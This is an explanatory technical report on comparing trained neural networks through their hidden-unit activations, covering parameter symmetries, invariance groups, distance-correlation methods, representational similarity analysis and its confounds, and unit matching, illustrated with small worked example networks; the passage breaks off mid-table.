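# Measuring functional similarity between trained neural networks from their hidden-unit activations

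## Why networks that do the same job can differ inside

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, mostly weights, which training sets from example data. Two networks can learn the same task equally well but end up with weights that don't resemble each other. If the networks also differ in size and layout, their weights can't even be paired up for comparison. Researchers who want to know whether two such networks work alike therefore give both the same inputs, record the numbers that their hidden units (the networks' internal elements) produce, and score how well the two records match.

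Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey the uses of similarity scores, including studies of how learning proceeds, the effects of extra width or depth, and how closely one network has learned to imitate another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, began with the more basic question of whether networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, end up with similar internals, and the answer depends on which internal differences count.

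### Units, weights and activations

The simplest design is the feedforward network, in which numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed activation function to the result. Three activation functions recur below. The ReLU, max(0, z), replaces negative values with zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

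For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the whole computation is

h = σ(Wx + b), then y = a·h + β.

Here x is the input, W holds the incoming weights with one row per hidden unit, b holds the hidden units' biases, and σ is the activation function. The list h contains the hidden activations, a contains the outgoing weights, and β is the output bias. Deeper networks repeat the first step, with each layer taking the previous layer's activations as input.

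A researcher runs the network on a fixed list of inputs, called the probe set, and records the layer's activations in a matrix. Each row of this activation matrix holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one hidden unit's responses to all the inputs. The matrix is the layer's representation of the probe set. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, produce grids of numbers, which researchers usually flatten into a single row per input.

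This report uses a small example throughout. Network A has two inputs, two ReLU hidden units and one output. Its first hidden unit passes on the first input and its second passes on the second. All biases are zero, and the outgoing weights are 2 and 3. Network B is network A with its hidden units in the opposite order. Network C is network A with the first unit's incoming weights multiplied by ten and its outgoing weight divided by ten.

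| Input | Activations in A | Activations in B | Activations in C | Output of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (10, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | 5 |
| Outgoing weights | 2 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 0.2 and 3 | |

The three networks give the same output for these inputs and for every other input, yet they have three different activation matrices.

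### Many sets of weights for one function

Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in different orders, because each unit in the next layer sums its inputs and order has no effect on a sum. Swapping two units in a layer leaves the output unchanged, provided each keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Ten units have 10! orderings, about 3.6 million, and in a deeper network the counts for the separate layers multiply. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) traces the systematic search for such symmetries to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

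Tanh units have a second symmetry. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the sign of a unit's incoming weights and bias flips the sign of its activation, and flipping the sign of its outgoing weights restores the output. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, from 1993, analyses sign flips and reorderings as one algebraic group. For a single layer of ten tanh units, the two symmetries give 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, weight settings that compute the same function.

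Nearly the same change works for sigmoid units. Reversing the sign of the incoming weights and bias turns an activation h into 1 − h, so the next layer's bias must also be corrected. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) extends its results on tanh networks to sigmoid networks through the identity σ(t) = (1 + tanh(t/2))/2. The identity also shows that a tanh network and a sigmoid network can compute the same function when each sigmoid activation is half the corresponding tanh activation plus one half.

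Network C shows the scaling symmetry of ReLU units. For any positive number c, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer has finitely many reorderings, but c can vary continuously. Network A has nine parameters (four incoming weights, two hidden biases, two outgoing weights and an output bias). Because its two hidden units can each be rescaled in this way, only seven degrees of freedom remain for the function.

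It took longer to establish whether the list of symmetries is complete. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (September 2026) describes the existence and number of weight symmetries as open questions in general. Two months later, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that, for ReLU networks and their close relatives, including convolutional and residual designs, positive rescaling and reordering are the only function-preserving maps of the whole weight space within a certain class. Maps in this class are smooth enough that none can alter one region of the space and leave the rest unchanged.

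That theorem covers transformations that work for every setting of the weights, but particular networks can have further equivalents. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the example of a single ReLU unit with incoming weight 0. Its activation is always zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, yet no rescaling turns one setting into the other. Their survey also covers transformers, the design behind current language models, whose attention heads take the inner product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Multiplying all queries by any invertible matrix, and all keys by a second matrix that cancels the first, leaves every inner product unchanged. Two sets of weights with no activation function between them can therefore be transformed in far more ways than by reordering and rescaling.

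Redundant units add still more variety. Farrugia-Roberts works with tanh networks that have one hidden layer and calls a network reducible if a smaller one could compute the same function. This happens in four ways:

- a unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so nothing it does reaches the output;
- a unit has an incoming weight of zero, so it produces a constant that the output bias could supply;
- two units have identical incoming weights and biases;
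- two units have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

Unit 1 of network A could likewise be split into two copies, each with outgoing weight 1. The output would stay the same, but the activation matrix would gain a column. Two identical units with opposite outgoing weights would cancel, however large their activations. Exactly reducible networks make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible weight settings, but as Farrugia-Roberts points out, training does not sample weights at random and may favour simpler solutions.

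Weights are therefore a poor basis for comparison. The straight-line distance between the weights of A and C is about 9.2, and using a factor of a thousand instead of ten would increase it to about 1,000 without changing the function. Yet a much smaller change to A, raising one outgoing weight from 3 to 3.5, alters two of the three outputs.

One could try to remove the symmetries first. Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure for one-hidden-layer tanh networks that merges or deletes redundant units, flips signs until the incoming weights are positive, and sorts the units. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the procedure gives the same result for both. However, separately trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function, and the approach fails for near matches. Two networks can have very similar outputs even when no choice of equivalent weights brings their parameters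 close together. Bioli and colleagues could rule out this known instability only in part, and only near tanh networks without redundant units.

### Agreement, equivalence and similarity

Several relations between networks are easy to confuse. Output agreement means that two networks give the same outputs on the inputs tested. For classifiers, people often use a weaker measure, counting how often both networks rank the same class first, even if they assign it different probabilities. Functional equivalence, as Deng and colleagues define it, requires equal outputs for every input in the domain. Functional similarity is a matter of degree, judged by comparing outputs or by testing whether part of one network can replace part of the other. Representational similarity is similarity between the networks' activation matrices.

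Outputs are easier to compare than hidden units because each output has a fixed meaning, whereas hidden units have no labels. For example, column 4 of the output might be the score for "cat" in both classifiers. Klabunde and colleagues note that a measure allowing outputs to be reordered would be absurd, since it would treat a confident "cat" and a confident "dog" as the same answer.

Two networks can agree on every input in a probe set and still compute different functions. Suppose network A gains a third hidden unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2), with an outgoing weight of 100. The new unit produces zero on the three probe inputs, so the network's outputs remain 2, 3 and 5. On the input (2, 2), however, network A gives 10 and the enlarged network gives 210. The activation matrix doesn't reveal this difference either, because the new unit's column contains only zeros. Klabunde and colleagues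 note that, in practice, two networks may agree because the test inputs are easy to classify, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to bring out the differences.

Mathematical results limit how tanh networks that compute the same function can differ inside, but a finite probe set cannot make use of them. Bioli and colleagues show that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer agree throughout any open region of inputs, however small, they agree everywhere. If neither has redundant units, their weights then differ only by reordering and sign flips, as Sussmann proved in 1992 for networks that agree on all inputs. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993) proves a comparable result for typical networks with several hidden layers. ReLU networks have no such general guarantee. For example, the enlarged version of network A matches the original wherever x₁ + x₂ is at most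 2, which is an unbounded region, but differs from it when the sum is greater than 2.

Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two networks' outputs differ substantially, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. Matching outputs, however, do not support any conclusion about the hidden layers. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved how far those layers can vary while the network's function stays fixed.

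### Which differences to leave out

A measure of representational similarity needs a rule, called an invariance, that specifies which changes to an activation matrix should not affect the score. Formally, a measure m is invariant to a set of transformations if m(X, Y) = m(φ(X), ψ(Y)) for all φ and ψ in the set. The set must form a group, which means, among other things, that every permitted change has a permitted reversal. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) explains that the group requirement ensures that aligning X to Y gives the same score as aligning Y to X.

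The narrowest group in common use contains only permutations of the columns. It treats A and B as identical and requires every unit in one network to have a counterpart in the other. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* calls this the most stringent notion of similarity.

The next group, the orthogonal transformations, includes rotations, reflections and permutations. Each one multiplies the activation matrix by a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, which preserves every distance and angle between rows. Rotating network A's activations by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). The three points keep their arrangement, but each column now mixes the two original units. Sign flips are reflections, so this group covers both symmetries of tanh units. It does not cover the change from network A to network C, because the activations for the second and third inputs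 are one apart in A and ten apart in C.

The broadest of the three groups contains every invertible linear map, including those that stretch some directions and shrink others. Network C's matrix is network A's with the first column multiplied by ten, so a measure that is invariant to these maps gives A and C a perfect match. Raghu and colleagues argued for this choice in 2017 because the next layer can undo any such map. If an invertible matrix M changes the activations from X to XM, changing the following weights from W to M⁻¹W keeps the product the same.

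Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a measure unaffected by both rotation and the separate rescaling of units is unaffected by every invertible linear change. This follows because any invertible matrix is the product of a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. A measure can be unaffected by multiplying all activations by one common factor without this consequence, and many are.

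Adding a constant to a unit's activation need not change the network's output, because the next layer's bias can cancel it. Most methods therefore centre the activation matrix first, subtracting from each column its mean over the probe set. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) attributes the shift invariance of its distances to this step. Each column of network A has mean 2/3, so its centred rows are (1/3, −2/3), (−2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3). Network C's centred rows are the same except that the first entry of each is ten times as large. Centring also turns h and 1 − h, the activations related by the sigmoid symmetry, into exact negatives of each other. Because centring moves the origin, it changes angles measured from the origin but preserves distances between inputs.

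Choosing a group means deciding which differences between networks matter. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore rotations but not arbitrary linear maps, because training is sensitive to scale. With the usual random starting weights, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged, whereas a general linear map alters it. They also found that networks with different starting weights developed similar dominant directions of variation, and a measure invariant to all linear maps would discard this similarity. By their argument, the factor of ten in network C is a real difference. Someone interested only in what a linear readout (a weighted sum of hidden activations) could extract has reason to ignore it, at least if the readout's weights can take any size. In some settings, a measure shouldn't ignore even rotations. Klabunde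 and colleagues mention word representations whose axes have meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", which a rotation would scramble.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, derive the symmetry group from the network's activation function. For each activation function, they find the invertible linear maps that can be applied before the function and replaced by an invertible map after it. For ReLU, these are permutations combined with positive rescaling of individual units. Both B and C therefore match A, but general rotations are excluded.

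They tested the difference on a five-layer image classifier with an accuracy of about 87 per cent. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. A random permutation with rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did. The rotation came before the ReLU, which then set a different group of negative values to zero. If the rotation is instead applied after the ReLU, the next layer's weights can reverse it exactly. The result therefore supports the view that individual units have a special role in ReLU networks, but it does not settle whether a comparison of recorded activations should allow rotation.

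## Comparing distances between activation patterns, 1989 to 2008

One of the earliest numerical methods for comparing hidden layers came out of a philosophical dispute about meaning. In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a neural network represents inputs with similar meanings as nearby points in a space of activations. Each hidden unit supplies one coordinate, so a layer of three units places every input at a point in three-dimensional space. Churchland later illustrated the idea with a space of faces, whose dimensions include features such as nose width.

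Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, also philosophers, replied in 1992 that concepts can occupy similar positions only within one space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions stand for the same things. Deciding whether two dimensions stand for the same thing raises the original problem of sameness of meaning again. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) restated the objection for neural networks. Two networks may have different weights and different numbers of hidden units, and the units have no labels, so it is unclear how anyone could tell whether the networks represent their inputs in the same way.

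### Correlating two lists of distances

Researchers could already compare hidden layers by eye. In 1987 Sejnowski and Rosenberg had studied NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, by grouping its hidden activation patterns into a tree according to their closeness. The tree put the hard "c" with "k" and separated vowels from consonants. Laakso and Cottrell knew of no accepted way to turn the resemblance between two such trees into a number, so they compared the distances themselves:

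1. Run both networks on the same m inputs and record the activation matrices X and Y.
2. Within each network, compute the straight-line distance between every pair of rows. For inputs i and j these are d_X(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and d_Y(i, j) = ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖. Each network yields a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances.
3. Put the two lists in the same order and compute their Pearson correlation, which is 1 when one list is an increasing straight-line function of the other and 0 when they have no linear relation.

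The procedure requires only that both networks receive the same inputs. It does not pair units across the networks, so the layers can have different widths.

Shifting all the points or applying an orthogonal transformation to them does not change the distances, so the score stays the same. Multiplying all the activations by a common factor has no effect either, because a correlation does not depend on the scale of either list. Adding the same amount to every distance also leaves the correlation unchanged, so two sets of points can get a perfect score even if their arrangements differ. For example, three inputs at distances of 1, 1 and 1.41 form a right-angled triangle, and three inputs at distances of 2, 2 and 2.41 form a narrower one, but the two lists of distances correlate perfectly.

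Scaling a single hidden unit's activations does change the score. Networks A, B and C compute the same function, but B has A's hidden units in reverse order and C multiplies the activations of A's first unit by ten. Their distances are as follows.

| Pair of inputs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 10 |

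The lists for A and B correlate at 1, and those for A and C at about 0.50. The enlarged unit dominates the distances in C, so the two pairs of inputs for which its activation differs are both about ten apart. Redundancy has a similar but smaller effect. Splitting A's first unit into two copies also preserves the function, but the new layer's list correlates with A's at 0.83.

The score can also overstate functional similarity. If A keeps its hidden layer but its second outgoing weight changes from 3 to −3, its outputs for the three inputs change from 2, 3 and 5 to 2, −3 and −1. The correlation between the old and new hidden distances is still exactly 1, because those distances do not depend on how the next layer uses the activations.

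### The colour-naming experiments

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on small networks that learned to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were 627 spectrophotometer readings, each recording the intensity of light at a series of wavelengths. For the first experiment they kept 12 measurements per sample and presented them in four ways, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species:

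- the "real" encoding gave each measurement as a decimal between 0 and 1;
- the "binary" encoding wrote each measurement as eight binary digits, for 96 inputs in all;
- the "Gaussian" encoding spread each measurement over five inputs as a bell-shaped bump;
- the "sequential" encoding discarded the measurements and gave only the sample's three-digit position in the list.

Because the list was in order of colour, a sample's position still gave some information about its category. For each encoding, the researchers trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different random weights. They then correlated the hidden-layer distances of every pair of networks.

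Networks with the same encoding always correlated at more than 0.87. Networks with different encodings correlated at more than 0.8 if the encodings were real, binary or Gaussian, and somewhat less strongly if one of them was sequential.

Part of this agreement was already present in the inputs. Before any training, the distances between samples under the real and Gaussian encodings correlated at nearly 1, so those networks would be expected to have similar hidden layers. The binary networks give better evidence that training increased the similarity, because their input distances correlated at only about 0.6 with those of the real and Gaussian encodings, and the hidden-layer distances correlated more strongly after training.

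The second experiment varied the width of the hidden layer from one to ten units, using the real encoding, now with all 61 measurements, and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among real-encoding networks with three to ten units, the mean correlation between networks of different widths was 0.934. The mean correlation between their hidden layers and their inputs was only 0.232, so the networks had not simply copied the input distances. The results for the sequential encoding were similar, with means of 0.934 between networks and 0.333 with the inputs. Different starting weights made little difference. Among ten further networks per encoding, all with five hidden units, the mean correlation was 0.929 for the real encoding and 0.944 for the sequential one.

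However, networks trained on the real encoding correlated with networks trained on the sequential encoding at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought the most likely cause was shorter training. The first experiment allowed up to 10,000 passes through the data, while the second stopped training any time after 500 passes if the error on held-out samples had not fallen for 50 passes. They did not test this explanation by training the same networks for longer, and the second experiment also changed the number of measurements and the order of presentation. The evidence that width hardly matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the form of the input hardly matters.

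The task may also explain some of the high scores. A network that names five colours correctly will tend to produce similar activations for samples of the same colour, so any two such networks will have short distances for many of the same pairs. The correlations could therefore be high even if the two networks differed in which reds were closest together. Laakso and Cottrell did not report separate correlations within each colour, which would have shown whether the networks were also similar at that level.

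### How far this answers Fodor and Lepore

Churchland called the method "a decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that it answered a different question. In a space of meanings, the dimensions are properties such as hardness or colour, and a concept's position records what someone believes about the thing. The method instead uses a space of activations, where each dimension is a neuron or hidden unit and the position along it records how active that unit is. Matching brain states across brains of different sizes would not automatically match the contents of those states.

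Fodor and Lepore gave the example of two people who each have a concept of rocks. One person's space has only the dimensions hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light. The other person's space adds a dimension for animacy, on which rocks rank above turtles. The two concepts coincide on the shared dimensions, but Fodor and Lepore doubted that anyone would call them similar.

This example works against Churchland's account of the method, in which the smaller space fits inside the larger one. It has less force against the distance correlation, which uses all the units in both networks. If the probe set included both living and non-living things, a hidden unit that responded to animacy would change the distances between them and lower the score. Laakso and Cottrell had also accepted one of Fodor and Lepore's premises, that in Churchland's theory a representation gets its meaning from its relations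 to other representations. If that view of meaning is right, and distances are the relevant relations, the correlation measures similarity of meaning. Fodor and Lepore did not hold that view, and they also thought a theory of meaning needed sameness, not just similarity. They noted that being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a sentence that is true of one condition can be false of the other.

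Another of their arguments applies directly to functional similarity. Suppose that a pattern of activity in a group of neurons causes an animal to flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, were part of a larger brain, the pattern might have a different effect or none, depending on what else the neurons connected to. Changing network A's outgoing weight from 3 to −3 is a small example. Laakso and Cottrell answered the technical part of the challenge by showing that a comparison between spaces with different numbers of dimensions is well defined and easy to compute, but their method does not establish that two networks with the same distances use them in the same way.

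### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists arrived at almost the same procedure while trying to solve a practical problem. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to connect measurements of brain activity, measurements of behaviour and computational models. A model has units, whereas a brain scanner records voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, and an electrode records single cells. To compare their activity directly, a researcher must first decide which unit corresponds to which voxel or cell. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry* that finding this correspondence can be difficult and generally requires separate experimental data. Researchers can avoid this step by comparing distances between activity patterns instead.

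The method, known as RSA, builds on work in psychology going back to Shepard and Chipman in 1970, who proposed that the relations among mental representations mirror the relations among the things represented. Its central object is the representational dissimilarity matrix. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the basic form as a square table with one row and one column per stimulus. Each entry gives the dissimilarity between the activity patterns for two stimuli. The table is symmetric, and its diagonal is zero because each stimulus there meets itself. For network A it is

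| | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The entries above the diagonal are the list that Laakso and Cottrell would have used. To compare two systems, a researcher builds a matrix for each from the same stimuli and correlates these entries. In 2008, Kriegeskorte and other colleagues compared humans and macaques using 92 images, which give 4,186 entries above the diagonal in each matrix. The two species' matrices were strikingly similar for the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region important for recognising objects. In both, the activity patterns for animate and inanimate things lay further apart than those for, say, human faces and human bodies.

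RSA leaves open how to measure dissimilarity, and the choice affects which changes to the activations leave the score the same. A common option is the correlation distance, 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between two activity patterns across the units. This distance does not change if one stimulus drives every unit twice as strongly, or if it raises every unit's activity by the same amount. Rotating the activations generally does change it, because computing r subtracts each pattern's average over the units, and a rotation mixes that average with other directions. Two studies can therefore both report "RSA" while using measures with different invariances. The correlation distance can also exaggerate differences between weak responses. If neither of two stimuli evokes a response, their patterns contain only noise, so r is near zero and the distance is large.

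Researchers often compare the matrices by rank correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank. This removes the assumption that the two sets of distances are linearly related, and it suits models that predict only which pairs should be further apart. For networks A and C, the usual form, Spearman's rank correlation, is 0.87 instead of 0.50, because the pair that is furthest apart in A is also furthest apart in C. Spearman's method gives A's two equal distances the same rank. Averaging the correlation over the possible ways of breaking such ties gives 0.75. Specialists now recommend this alternative because Spearman's method favours models that predict ties. The same activations give a different score under each of the three methods, so scores from different methods cannot be compared.

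### High scores from confounded stimuli

By the 2010s researchers were using RSA to argue that image-recognition networks work like the brain's visual system. A 2015 review by Kriegeskorte, for example, described the internal representations of deep networks as highly similar to those in the inferior temporal cortex of humans and other primates. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) challenged such conclusions in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* by building systems that use different features of the input but still get high RSA scores.

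Their simplest case has two systems that receive points on a plane. The similarity between two inputs depends on the straight-line distance between the points in one system, and on the angle between them as seen from the origin in the other. When the points form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), points in different clusters are far apart in both distance and angle, and the two systems' matrices correlate strongly. When the clusters lie around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart but in the same direction from the origin, the correlation is low, even though neither system has changed. In the first set of points, distance and angle were confounded, meaning they varied together, so the comparison could not separate them.

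Dujmović and colleagues then produced the same effect in the image classifier VGG-16. They trained one network normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and measured the distances between categories in its last convolutional layer. They trained other networks on copies of the photographs in which the position of one added pixel revealed the category. In one condition, they chose ten pixel positions so that the distances between them closely followed the category distances in the normal network. In a second condition, the pixel distances were unrelated to the category distances, and in a third, larger pixel distances went with smaller category distances.

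The normal network did not use the pixel. The others relied on it entirely, classifying perfectly when it was present and near chance when it was absent. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the normal network and the network whose pixel positions followed the category distances was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The networks with unrelated or opposite positions scored much lower. On images without the pixel, all three scored low.

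All three networks labeled the images with the pixel correctly, so their outputs could not explain why only one scored near the maximum. The position of the pixels determined the score. RSA did reveal the difference between the networks when the pixel was removed, as a simple accuracy test would have. The mistake was to draw a conclusion from stimuli on which two different strategies produce the same distances.

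The researchers repeated the test with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex. They used 3,200 images in eight categories and replaced the pixel with a small white patch. A network that relied only on the patch matched the monkeys' activity as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs, as long as the patch positions followed the distances in the monkeys' data.

In these tests, the researchers chose the pixels' positions to fit the brain's distances, and a natural confound might not match those distances so closely. In their final experiment, they therefore placed the pixels by hand according to category alone, without consulting the brain data. The images showed human and animal faces and bodies, and natural and artificial objects. Pixels for animate things went near one another, those for faces went near those for other faces, and so on. Networks trained on these pixels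 still matched human brain activity as well as a normally trained network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse. Any feature that tends to be more alike in a dog and a cat than in a dog and an aeroplane, such as colour or texture, could have the same effect. The colour-naming networks may have benefited from a simpler version of this effect, since all of them learned the same five categories.

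These experiments show that a confound can produce a high score, and that the structure of common image sets makes this plausible. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show that a confound explains any particular published result. They add that the responsible feature would be hard to find among the millions in natural photographs.

### Replies and repairs

Some theorists would not regard the pixel networks as counterexamples. Shimon Edelman proposed in 1998 that a representation is a pattern of similarities. On this definition, two systems with the same distances have the same representations, whatever features produced those distances. Laakso and Cottrell defended a similar position against Fodor and Lepore. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the definition leaves out what many researchers want to know, such as whether a visual system recognises objects by shape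 or by surface reflectance. It also makes similarity depend on the stimuli chosen, since two networks can match on one set of images and differ on another.

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen defended RSA's abstraction in 2019 by arguing that a later stage of processing may need only the differences between patterns, regardless of which neurons carry them. Dujmović and colleagues accept that it is useful to ignore how information is spread over neurons, but they object that RSA also ignores which properties of the stimulus the information is about.

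Much of the technical work on RSA since 2008 has gone into estimating the distances more accurately. Noise in brain recordings tends to push measured patterns apart, so the distances come out too large, and if the noise varies between stimuli, even their order can be wrong. The current open-source RSA toolbox, written in Python, can correct for this with cross-validated distances. This method multiplies the difference between two patterns in one set of recordings by the same difference in an independent set. Because random errors in the two sets are unrelated, they cancel on average, and two stimuli with identical true patterns get an average distance of zero. The toolbox can also give noisy channels less weight and account for the errors shared by distances that involve the same stimulus. One such corrected comparison is equivalent to CKA (centered kernel alignment), which machine-learning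 researchers introduced in 2019.

The toolbox also has better methods for judging how certain a result is. Researchers can repeatedly resample both the people and the stimuli in an experiment to estimate whether one model's advantage over another would hold for new people and stimuli. They can also compare each model's score with a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach given the noise in the data.

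None of this removes a confound in the stimuli. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even with perfectly measured distances. It occurs in their networks, although a trained classifier normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same image. Resampling doesn't help either if every image in the set contains the telltale pixel. It can show that a result would hold for more images of the same kind, but not which feature of the images produced it.

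Researchers can learn more by changing the stimuli. They can vary one feature while holding others fixed, or choose "controversial stimuli", images for which rival models make opposite predictions. They can also build a dissimilarity matrix from an explicit hypothesis, for example that brightness alone drives the responses, and test how well it fits. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues again urged researchers to manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways in a shorter paper on the same problem, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024). Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), raises a difficulty that better stimuli may not resolve. Different similarity measures within RSA identify different mechanisms as shared by a network and a brain, and the method does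 not determine which of these mechanisms matters for recognising objects.

RSA also discards information about individual units, which is why it doesn't need to match them. An earlier version of the Dujmović paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), quotes a warning from the neuroscientist James Haxby and colleagues that the method cannot show whether two brains contain units that respond to the same features. It also cannot use one person's responses to predict how another person's brain will respond to a new stimulus. Networks A and B have identical dissimilarity matrices, but those matrices don't show that A's first hidden unit does the same job as B's second.

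## Matching individual hidden units, from 2015

Showing that network A's first hidden unit does the same job as network B's second requires comparing individual units. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared units across networks that shared a design and a training set but started from different random weights. They asked whether such networks learn the same features, either in single units or in small groups of units that carry the same information, an outcome they called convergent learning.

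The researchers trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifiers were modelled on AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Their accuracies ranged only from 58.65 to 58.84 per cent, so any differences inside the networks had little effect on overall performance.

### Greedy and one-to-one matching

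Li and colleagues ran the networks on the validation images and recorded every unit's activations. In the convolutional layers, they treated each channel (one filter applied at every position in the image) as a single unit. They computed the Pearson correlation between every unit in a layer of one network and every unit in the same layer of another. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the first units of networks A and C correlate perfectly even though one is ten times as active as the other.

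A table of correlations can be turned into a matching in two ways. Greedy matching, which Li and colleagues call semi-matching, gives each unit its best partner and lets several units share one. One-to-one assignment gives every unit a different partner and maximises the sum of the correlations. Suppose that units a and b in one network have these correlations with units p and q in another:

| | p | q |
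|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Greedy matching pairs both a and b with p, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one assignment can use p only once. Pairing a with p leaves b with q, for a total of 1.0, whereas pairing b with p leaves a with q, for a total of 1.1. The assignment therefore gives p to b, even though a is more like p than b is, and the average falls to 0.55. A layer of 384 units has too many pairings to try them all, but standard algorithms find the best one efficiently.

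For most units in the image classifiers, the two methods gave the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may have different numbers of units for the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

The share of units with no counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 varied greatly between layers:

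| Convolutional layer | Units | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Some features therefore recur almost exactly, while others have no single-unit counterpart in the other network. The choice of correlation seems to have mattered little. When Li and colleagues instead used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations, seven of the eight best matches in the first layer stayed the same. However, they did not report what score to expect from unrelated representations (a null baseline), so the threshold of 0.5 is only a rough guide.

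### Matching small groups

A unit without a single counterpart might still correspond to a combination of units. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other. With activation matrices X and Y, they looked for the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ Σ|wᵢⱼ|.

The first term is the prediction error. The second, a LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer units in each prediction.

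In the first layer, the error was 0.170 without a penalty and 0.172 with λ = 0.001, so most of the weights were unnecessary. A somewhat stronger penalty raised the error to 0.235 and left an average of 4.7 units in each prediction. In the second layer, 2.5 units per prediction gave an error close to that of the unpenalised map. Predictions for the third to fifth layers were poor even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether those layers really differed between networks or whether the fitting had failed.

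"Convergent Learning" also looked for matching groups with several units from each network. One method started with the pair of units that had the largest prediction weight and kept merging units and groups into larger ones. Most of the smallest groups contained one unit from each network, and some larger groups had four from each. A second method, spectral clustering, placed the units of both networks in one graph, linked those with high correlations, and divided the graph where the links were weak. One group contained four units from the first network and three from the second that responded to green objects.

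Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share small subspaces, each a set of activation patterns spanned by a few units, but use different axes within them. The evidence is strongest in the first two layers, where the sparse predictions worked.

### What a rotation hides

Network A shows how two layers can share a subspace but not its axes. With (0, 0) added to its three probe inputs, its two hidden units are uncorrelated. Rotating its activations by 45 degrees gives these values:

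| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
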